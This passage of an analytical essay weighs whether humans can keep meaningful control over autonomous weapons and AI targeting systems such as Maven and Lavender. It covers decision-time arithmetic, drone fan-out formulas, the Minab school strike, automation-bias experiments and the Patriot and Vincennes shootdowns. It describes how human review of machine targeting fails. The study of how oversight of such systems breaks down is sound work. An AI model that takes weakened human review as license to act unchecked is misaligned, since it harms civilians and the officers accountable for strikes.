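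He also argues that the phrase draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Control of the steering had accidentally moved to another station, which confused the crew. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences. Advance control relies heavily on design and testing, so it requires developers and installers to be accountable too.

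DiNapoli allows for advance control. He considers control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system does. Designers, operators and supervisors can all contribute, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He does not require that someone be able to intervene in each attack. He compares the supervisor of a drone swarm to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control each kernel but can stop the oven if the popcorn starts to burn.

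This definition is still partly open to his own criticism, because it sets no minimum for how much a person must understand or shape. One stage can also only partly make up for another. A thousand trials might show that a munition recognizes a certain radar perfectly, but the commander still wouldn't know from them who is standing next to one today. And a supervisor who waits for the first signs of trouble, as in the popcorn example, has already let some wrong attacks happen.

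### Limits that would keep control real

Welsh (2019) drafted two versions of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The first would require a human between the selection of a target and the attack. The second would accept a human in the wider loop, which includes defining the class of targets. The second version would permit both radar searches, because a person defined the class in each.

A better test is whether the commander can predict before launch, with good reason, roughly what the weapon will hit. This requires limiting the weapon's area and time of operation enough for reconnaissance to cover whatever might enter the area. A weapon that can strike repeatedly also needs a limit on the number of attacks, and a longer mission needs a new decision whenever the earlier information is out of date.

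The type of target matters as much. A military radar gives off a distinctive signal, but people are much harder to specify. DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat. Several men in the area might fit, or the intended target might not be wearing a hat. Limits on time or area would not make up for such a poor description.

If the link fails, the limits should stay fixed or become tighter. A munition that can't reach its commander might finish an attack on a target that a person had already identified, but it shouldn't widen its search. The robot ambulance did the opposite. Keeping to these limits would cause some missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

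Holding people responsible for decisions made in advance also requires records. If DiNapoli's drone kills the wrong man because too many people fitted the description, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If it mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never tell the two colors apart and nobody had told the commander, the trainers may be responsible. In 2015 AIV and CAVV suggested that autonomous weapons carry recorders so that investigators could find the cause of a failure.

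Finally, the commander's limits may need to be stricter than the law. DiNapoli describes an autonomous drone that follows enemy fighters out of a crowded street and fires in a quieter one. The strike is lawful but kills several bystanders, and one block later there would have been no bystanders. He uses the case to argue for keeping humans involved. A commander could also have ordered the drone to wait for a clear street, but only if they had foreseen the situation before launch. Longer missions require the commander to foresee more such situations.

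## Whether a person has time to decide

A commander who sets limits before launch can take a day to do so, but someone who has to approve or stop an attack already under way may have only seconds. Adams's claim that people *can't* keep control depends mostly on how much time they have. They may face a missile that will arrive whether or not they have decided, a group of drones that all need attention, or a list of targets that software lengthens faster than people can read it. The time available for a decision is simple to calculate in each case, but it differs greatly between them.

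### An incoming missile

The longest time a person can have to decide is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, divided by the missile's speed. If a ship detects a missile at 25 kilometers, the missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds at 900 meters per second.

For a missile that skims the waves, 25 kilometers is a realistic detection distance because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until then. A radar can detect an object up to about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers away, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in meters. With the radar at 15 meters and the missile at 5, the distance is about 25 kilometers. Raising the radar to 30 meters adds less than 7 kilometers.

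The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. The radar has to confirm that the echo is real and moving toward the ship, somebody or something has to identify it, and the interceptor has to fly out and hit it far enough away that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. The time left for a decision is

*t* = (*R* − *d*)/*v* − *s* − *d*/*u*

where *R* is the detection range, *d* the distance at which the interceptor must hit, *v* the missile's speed, *s* the time for tracking and identification, and *u* the interceptor's speed. Suppose the interceptor must hit at 3 kilometers and flies at 600 meters per second, and tracking and identification take 10 seconds (all invented figures).

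| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time until it is 3 km away | 73 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Left after 10 seconds of tracking and 5 of interceptor flight | 58 seconds | 9 seconds |

An alert crew with 58 seconds can look at the track, check for friendly aircraft and press a button, but with nine seconds it can only press the button. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, one officer has about two seconds for each, and nobody has time for a second shot if the first misses.

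Navies and armies long ago accepted weapons that can engage without a human pulling the trigger. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants people to keep the decision to kill, calls such weapons "a half-century-old reality". Its examples include Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot. The group proposes that Congress set a five-second minimum for human decisions, but even that rule would exempt time-critical defenses.

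So Adams is right about fast missiles. People also lose relatively little by giving up the decision there, because hardly any civilian aircraft fly at 900 meters per second just above the waves. But the time limit depends partly on equipment. A radar aircraft at 3,000 meters could see the same missile from about 235 kilometers, giving the ship more than four minutes against the fast missile and 13 against the slow one.

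Many air defense targets are now also much slower. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometers, and a person can easily judge one drone in that time. If a hundred come at once, one officer has five seconds for each. The limit then comes from the number of drones, and adding officers could ease it, at least as long as there are enough guns and interceptors.

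### One operator, many drones

Researchers who study how people work with robots have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, a number they call fan-out. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs, each time, to see what is happening and give new instructions. Fan-out is the first divided by the second, plus one:

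FO = NT/IT + 1

If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention and can then go 60 seconds without it, one operator can handle five drones, because 60 seconds is enough time to attend to the other four.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on offensive swarms, credits the formula to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits Olsen and Wood with a simpler version, which divides a robot's "activity time" by its interaction time. The two versions give the same result if activity time runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. If it covers only the time when the robot is alone, the simpler version gives four drones in this example instead of five.

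Neither version includes time the operator spends waiting. Suppose the operator also has to wait 15 seconds each time for video to arrive over a slow link, or for headquarters to answer, and can't turn to another drone meanwhile. Each interaction then takes 30 seconds, and the fan-out drops to 60/30 + 1, or three.

Five drones would also keep the operator busy every second, which works only if they need help in turn. Real drones can need help while the operator is busy with another one. If the times between requests and the lengths of the interactions vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, as in the standard queueing model), each of the five drones waits about 19 seconds on average for the operator, which is longer than the interaction itself. With three drones, the average wait is about 7 seconds. A 19-second wait may not matter for a drone circling over a field, but it might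 for one that has found a truck about to drive into a village.

A low average workload can hide times when several robots need a person at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests of single robots, that one person helping ten robots learn tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush would be busy only 9 to 31% of the time. The paper adds that these averages don't show how many robots could need help at once or how long they could wait.

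Experiments give a wide range of answers:

- Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search. The benefit of extra robots leveled off at about eight, though they suspected that the number depended heavily on the task.
- Earlier work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* found that one operator could command between eight and twelve robots.
- *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of only 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan for itself, and 1.66 when it couldn't. Each robot was therefore taking up 43% or 60% of the person's time.
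- *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of pilots supervising inspection drones. In pilot tests, a drone needed something about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took 38 seconds, 5 of them just to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could manage about seven drones. Other interactions took different times, and the researchers settled on fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

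These experiments measured how many robots a person can keep working, not how well the person judges what each robot is about to do, and no participant had to decide whether to kill. The usual ways of raising fan-out can reduce that judgment. One is to let the robots do more by themselves, so that they need attention less often. Another, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* recommends, is to send a single command to many robots. If an operator orders ten drones to attack whatever they find in a field, the operator makes one decision for all ten attacks, and the formula counts it as one short interaction.

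The formula can also support an argument against Adams if the drones fly themselves and need a person only to approve attacks. If each drone finds a possible target every 30 minutes and an officer takes a minute to judge it, the fan-out is 1,800/60 + 1, or 31. Two officers, a small crew by Predator standards, could then approve every attack by a swarm of fifty. The arrangement fails if all fifty drones find a target at the same moment, because the last would wait 24 minutes and might run out of fuel or be shot down in that time.

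Human approval is therefore practical for a swarm that searches for targets slowly, and much less so for one that attacks all at once. For swarms between these extremes, a military can allow more time for each decision by adding operators or sending fewer drones, but a defender can't choose how many drones the enemy sends.

### How software builds a target list

Before software did much of the work, an analyst who wanted to add a building to a target list had to make a case for it. That meant finding out from photographs, intercepted messages and reports what the building was for, then persuading other people, including military lawyers. An AI decision-support system changes the order of the work:

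1. It *fuses* the data, which means matching images, radar tracks, intercepts and reports that refer to the same place or person, and showing them on one map.
2. It *nominates* targets by flagging whatever resembles the things it has learned to recognize.
3. It *ranks* them, for example by importance, and may suggest which aircraft and munition to use.
4. It *passes* them to a person for approval, together with the evidence.

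The officer at the end now accepts or rejects a finished case instead of building one. This is the third level on Sharkey's scale, and it makes automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, more likely.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour, while one who spends ten minutes on each can approve six. Both are in the loop, and a monthly report that counted only approvals would make the first look thirty times as productive.

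The American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video when there was more of it than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until 2018 and left after its employees protested (Defense One, 2026). Staff can now use Maven to plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The program can suggest targets and help rank the ways to hit them, down to the fuel and munitions.

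Claude, Anthropic's language model, is one component of Maven, and it scans and summarizes documents. Press accounts often credit it with more. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* attributes a similar number of strike options to Maven as a whole, which drew on satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other feeds. NDTV's account fits better with what Defense One and Albergotti describe.

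Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, which sells Maven, said that the system had let the Pentagon cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes raising questions of accountability* (2026). Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, published a similar comparison in 2024 that explains where the numbers come from. An Army corps that used Maven in exercises judged that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on the corps's assessment of its own exercises and on a war two decades earlier, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon actually cut 1,980 analysts.

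The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. With 20 people sharing the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

How much people have to check depends on how often the software is wrong. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%, according to figures first published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. If nominations had a similar error rate, people would have to catch about 400 mistakes in every 1,000. Maven's accuracy is probably higher now, because image recognition has improved a lot since then. But accuracy also varies by location. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Russia or Germany.

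The Pentagon is making Maven permanent. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary wrote in a memo that it would become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every American regional command was already using Maven.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers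 also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli army denied this, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

Part of this disagreement is about what to call the software, since a database that combines sources and a program that scores people can be the same thing. The disagreement about checking is more serious. The army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. The officers were anonymous and some may have had reasons to exaggerate, but there were six of them, and several described unflattering conduct of their own.

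If the officers were right, lack of time doesn't explain the 20 seconds. At that rate, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 17 shifts of 12 hours. An army of Israel's size could have assigned 17 officers to the list, and working the same shifts, they could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about a month.

More time to decide helps when it lets an officer consult a source that the software didn't use. If the only evidence is a score and the data behind it, the officer might learn everything useful from it in two minutes, so having ten doesn't guarantee a good decision.

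### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

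A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long people considered each target, because many people can work at the same time and the military had chosen a large share of the targets long before. Former military officials told Albergotti that Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has built up over decades, that lawyers scrutinize the list, and that people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

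On a day like that, giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes of an officer's time takes 167 hours of work, which 14 officers can do in one 12-hour shift. Giving each target a full hour takes 84 officers. If 2,000 people shared the work for one shift, each target would get 24 hours of work, compared with 14 minutes if 20 people shared it. By this arithmetic, the cut in staff that Palantir advertises matters much more than the speed of the software, and a military chooses whether to make that cut.

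Officials present AI as an aid to human decision-makers. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that it "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" (NDTV). But Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti about "short-circuiting critical human review". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

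### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 120 children, and reported total death tolls range from more than 150 to 175. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, the head of Central Command told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said "mistakes are made".

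A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission had asked for information and a meeting with American officials but got no answer.

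The school stood on or beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Albergotti, satellite images showed that someone had added new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labeled the building a military objective. Officers are supposed to check old data against newer satellite images from another agency. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building had been on the approved list as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while another said that there was an arms depot in the same area and that officials might have confused the two.

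In 2019 an intelligence analyst wrote in a note that the site looked different. Investigators found that others missed the note and that the military's systems didn't share information with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

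Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. The military's preliminary inquiry examined the possibility, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to the New York Times account in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the list. So did Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge. He told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" and that relying on outdated images was common.

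These accounts make it unlikely that a program misidentified an image of a school as a barracks. They leave open whether Maven ranked the building, or presented the old record in a way that made it look recently checked to the people who approved the target. The agency that supplies the newer images also uses Maven, so the software may have been part of the check that failed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the Pentagon had the evidence to answer much of this almost immediately, but it had still not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike.

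Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can compare old and new images of every site on a list and search the internet for each address. That is plausible and would be a good use of AI, but someone has to ask for the comparison. A program that assumes the list is correct will only help a military act on its errors faster. Reviewers who noticed something odd could send a target for computer analysis, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

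### Who sets the pace?

Völkerrechtsblog notes that people attributed the failure to check the data to the fast-moving opening phase of the war, while CNN's sources attributed it to "expediency". Neither explanation involves a deadline set by Iran. The building had been there for years, and the United States and Israel chose the day.

On the first day, an attacker wants to hit as much as possible before the enemy hides its launchers and disperses its commanders. That is a reason to strike many targets at once, but it doesn't explain why nobody could check them the week before, since an attacker planning a surprise has more time to prepare than almost anyone else in war.

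The cases differ mainly in who controls the time available:

| Attack | Who sets the time limit | What would give people longer |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | The enemy | Radar aircraft, longer-range interceptors |
| Hitting a mobile launcher about to fire | Mostly the enemy | Watching it earlier, so that identification is already done |
| Approving attacks by a drone swarm | Mostly the attacker, who decides how many drones each operator has | More operators, or attacks spread over a longer time |
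| Bombing a building on a list | The attacker | More reviewers, or a later date |

Only the first two support Adams directly. The mobile launcher is the weaker of the two, because a crew that has been following it for an hour can make most of the decision before the last minute. According to Albergotti, AI helps militaries most with unknown or moving targets, so here software could give people more time by finding the launcher sooner, though it could also take time away.

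Strikes on fixed buildings support a different claim, that militaries may give up human judgment even when they have time for it. Adams expected people to fall behind because machines would be too fast and data too plentiful. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources were right, officers fell behind because their superiors wanted more targets than the assigned officers could examine properly. The result looks much like abstract oversight, but a general could reverse it by assigning more people or accepting fewer strikes. Neither would give an operator more time to respond to a missile 28 seconds away.

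A defender of the faster pace could answer that a military at war can never entirely choose its own speed. If Iran's missiles are hitting American bases, each hour spent reviewing targets may lead to more American deaths, and a campaign that finishes sooner might kill fewer people overall. This argument has some force for launchers and the depots that supply them. But for most fixed targets the delay is small, because the reviews can run in parallel. For Minab, ten minutes might have been enough to find the school's listing.

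## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Giving a reviewer ten minutes with a target file helps only if the reviewer uses the time to look for mistakes. A veto can't add wrong attacks, but the number it prevents depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer notices.

Automation bias makes people miss a machine's mistakes in two ways. They may follow its wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or fail to act because it didn't alert them, which they call an error of omission. An officer who approves targets from a list is mostly at risk of errors of commission, while a supervisor who watches an automatic gun is more at risk of errors of omission.

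### The tasks left over for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why supervision is hard, describes civilian process plants and aircraft cockpits, whose designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much of the work as they could. The operator then had to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over if it failed.

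People are badly suited to monitoring a machine for mistakes. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on skills that operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have them.

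The operator also needs to know what has been happening. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on it heavily understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions after the failure. The effect was smaller for those who had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working on the problem to watching the system work on it.

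Bainbridge's last difficulty is more basic. If an organization installs a computer because it decides better than a person, it can't expect that person to check each decision, because it has no clear way to choose between their answers when they disagree. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task". It is close to impossible for the supervisor of a ship's gun, who has the same radar data as the computer and less time. It is easier for an officer reviewing a building on a target list, who may be able to find out things that the computer doesn't know.

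Bainbridge thought better automation could make the operator more crucial, as Adams did 18 years later. But Adams expected militaries to respond by removing the operator, while Bainbridge thought taking operators out of the routine work made them perform badly in an emergency. In her view, the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

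She accepted that some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. Engineers then have to build a reliable automatic response, and if they can't, and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the machine do it. A munition searching for radars can usually shut down by not attacking, but a ship's gun can't safely do the same, because holding fire may mean losing the ship.

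### Experiments with wrong advice

The US Navy was planning a version of its Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight to a newly appeared target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send. They trained 64 students at the University of Virginia for about 90 minutes and gave them a qualifying quiz. Each student then chose a missile from a printed table twice, once with the computer's recommendations marked on it and once without. For half the students, the best choice depended on intelligence that the computer couldn't take into account, so its recommendation was wrong.

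The recommendations made students faster but no more accurate overall. Students with a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than students with a correct one, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The evidence is modest because each student made only two decisions, and weighing the extra intelligence may itself have made the task harder.

In an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain cite, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with correct advice than with none, but worse with wrong advice than with none. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports similar results for errors of omission, from an experiment that compared people on the same events with and without an automated aid. People did modestly better with the aid when it worked, but having it also caused them to miss events that they would otherwise have caught.

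In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

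People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

However, changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Many had good reason to want help, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

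### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
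|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

For the cadets, the second and third rows seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with their first answer, although the paper says these rows cover rounds in which the AI contradicted it. The paper counts 516 such contradictions, but 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four out of nine, would have had only about 524 rounds with *any* AI advice. A cadet who was right and whom the AI confirmed had nothing to change, yet this would be counted as rejecting correct advice. So the 44.4% is probably a poor measure of distrust of AI, and the last row is the better measure of automation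 bias.

Cadets did about twice as well as civilians on that measure, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they were told it was well tested. Training may explain these differences, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The results also may not apply to officers deciding whom to attack, since the cadets were students looking at pictures.

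Both experiments also had participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a safeguard that targeting software usually lacks. An officer reviewing a target nomination sees the machine's answer first, which makes it harder to form an independent view. Automation bias could well be worse in real targeting than in these experiments.

### What a reviewer changes

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, which is the 10% error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. Suppose also that a reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong targets and 18 of the right ones (these two figures are invented).

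| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejected | 30 | 18 | 48 | |
| Approved | 70 | 882 | 952 | 7.4% |

The reviewer has prevented 30 wrong attacks, which may have saved many lives, but has also approved 70 wrong targets. If the commander finds the review reassuring and doubles the number of nominations, the military will attack 140 wrong targets, more than the 100 it would have attacked without review at the original number of nominations.

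If a better program makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, and the reviewer still catches 30% of wrong targets and rejects 2% of right ones, the reviewer will reject 3 wrong targets and about 20 right ones. About seven in eight of the reviewer's objections are then mistaken, whereas most were correct with the first program, so a sensible reviewer would learn to object less. This fits a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

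The better program still leads to far fewer wrong attacks, about 7 instead of 70. But human review prevents only three attacks when the program is this good, so a critic of human approval could fairly ask whether it is worth the delay. The answer depends partly on which attacks it prevents, because even three matter a great deal if one would have hit a school.

More reviewers would help if they noticed different things. If each caught 30% of the mistakes that earlier reviewers had missed and rejected 2% of the correct targets, eight reviewers in a row would bring the first program's error rate below 1%. Eight people reading the same file would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

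### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the board found a chain of human and mechanical failures and criticized the displays, software, protocols and whole operating philosophy as unsuited to the mission.

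The Army had encouraged its Patriot crews to rely on the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, and its training consisted largely of rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to the crews' confidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crews came to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

In some of the incidents, though, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human was in the loop and could refuse to attack. The operator still confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the system had misidentified. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

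The Army took this approach because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and a crew that hesitates may die. But the crews also had friendly aircraft flying overhead, and habits suited to ballistic missiles are dangerous to those aircraft.

### What the Vincennes crew believed

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

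Writers draw opposite lessons from this incident. Jones (2015) writes in *The Ironies of Automation Law* that the ship's radar system identified the airliner as an enemy and nobody was willing to challenge it, which would mean the crew trusted the machine too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognize this, which would mean they trusted it too little.

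The official inquiry doesn't fully support either version. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data. But Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The contact's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then announced it was an F-14 fighter, though one officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft.

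Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history from the Navy's own historical office, fills in much of what went wrong.

| | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, the civilian signal | Also Mode II, a military signal, which most likely came from an F-14 on the ground |
| Height | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending toward the ship |
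| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Unknown | F-14 |

Crowe found the error about the airliner's altitude the most puzzling, and Cox traces it partly to the computer. Aegis had at first labeled the airliner as track 4474, then switched it to 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using. The system reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not the airliner.

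The crew misread accurate data, partly because of a confusing design, while their ship was in a gunfight and turning so hard that loose objects flew across the control room. The computer had not identified the aircraft as an airliner or an enemy, so the crew had no such judgment to overrule or obey. Crowe recommended better displays, including one on the main screen showing whether a contact was climbing or descending.

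He also argued that the errors hadn't decided the outcome, because even without them the captain had less than five minutes to deal with an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and wasn't answering warnings. This conclusion was convenient for the Navy, and events aboard USS Sides make it harder to accept. The Sides was not in a gunfight, but its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the contact was an F-14. He saw that it was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than his own, so he, rather than anyone on the Vincennes, may have been the one who trusted Aegis too much.

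Whether an automatic system would have done better depends on the firing criteria that people would have written long before. A system that checked altitude and the civilian signal before firing might have spared the airliner, but one that fired at any "assumed hostile" contact within ten miles would also have shot it down.

### How to make supervisors better

Defenders of human supervision respond to this record first by pointing to training, and the cadets' results are encouraging. Bainbridge recommended that operators practice on simulators, with rare failures that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't, and that they run the process by hand for part of each shift if possible. Operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems.

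Training people to trust the machine less is not enough. The Army taught its Patriot crews to rely on automation, while the Navy's training and doctrine for Aegis favored human decisions. Crews of both systems shot down aircraft they should have spared.

Changing what the machine displays may help more. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the computer should rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, a tedious job that it does well, but should leave the controller to compare the rest without a recommendation. Controllers would lose some speed, since the recommendations had made students faster. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

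The most valuable change is probably to give reviewers evidence that the software didn't use and have them reach a view before they see its answer. If this let the reviewer in the earlier example catch 80 of the 100 wrong targets while still rejecting 18 right ones, 20 of the 902 approved targets, or 2.2%, would be wrong. In Minab, a newer satellite image or a business listing could have provided that evidence. However, finding such evidence takes staff whom a military may have hoped to do without.

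People and machines can also do better together than either does alone. Jones cites a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs using computers beat both grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at working with their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which suggests that the advantage of working together can be temporary.

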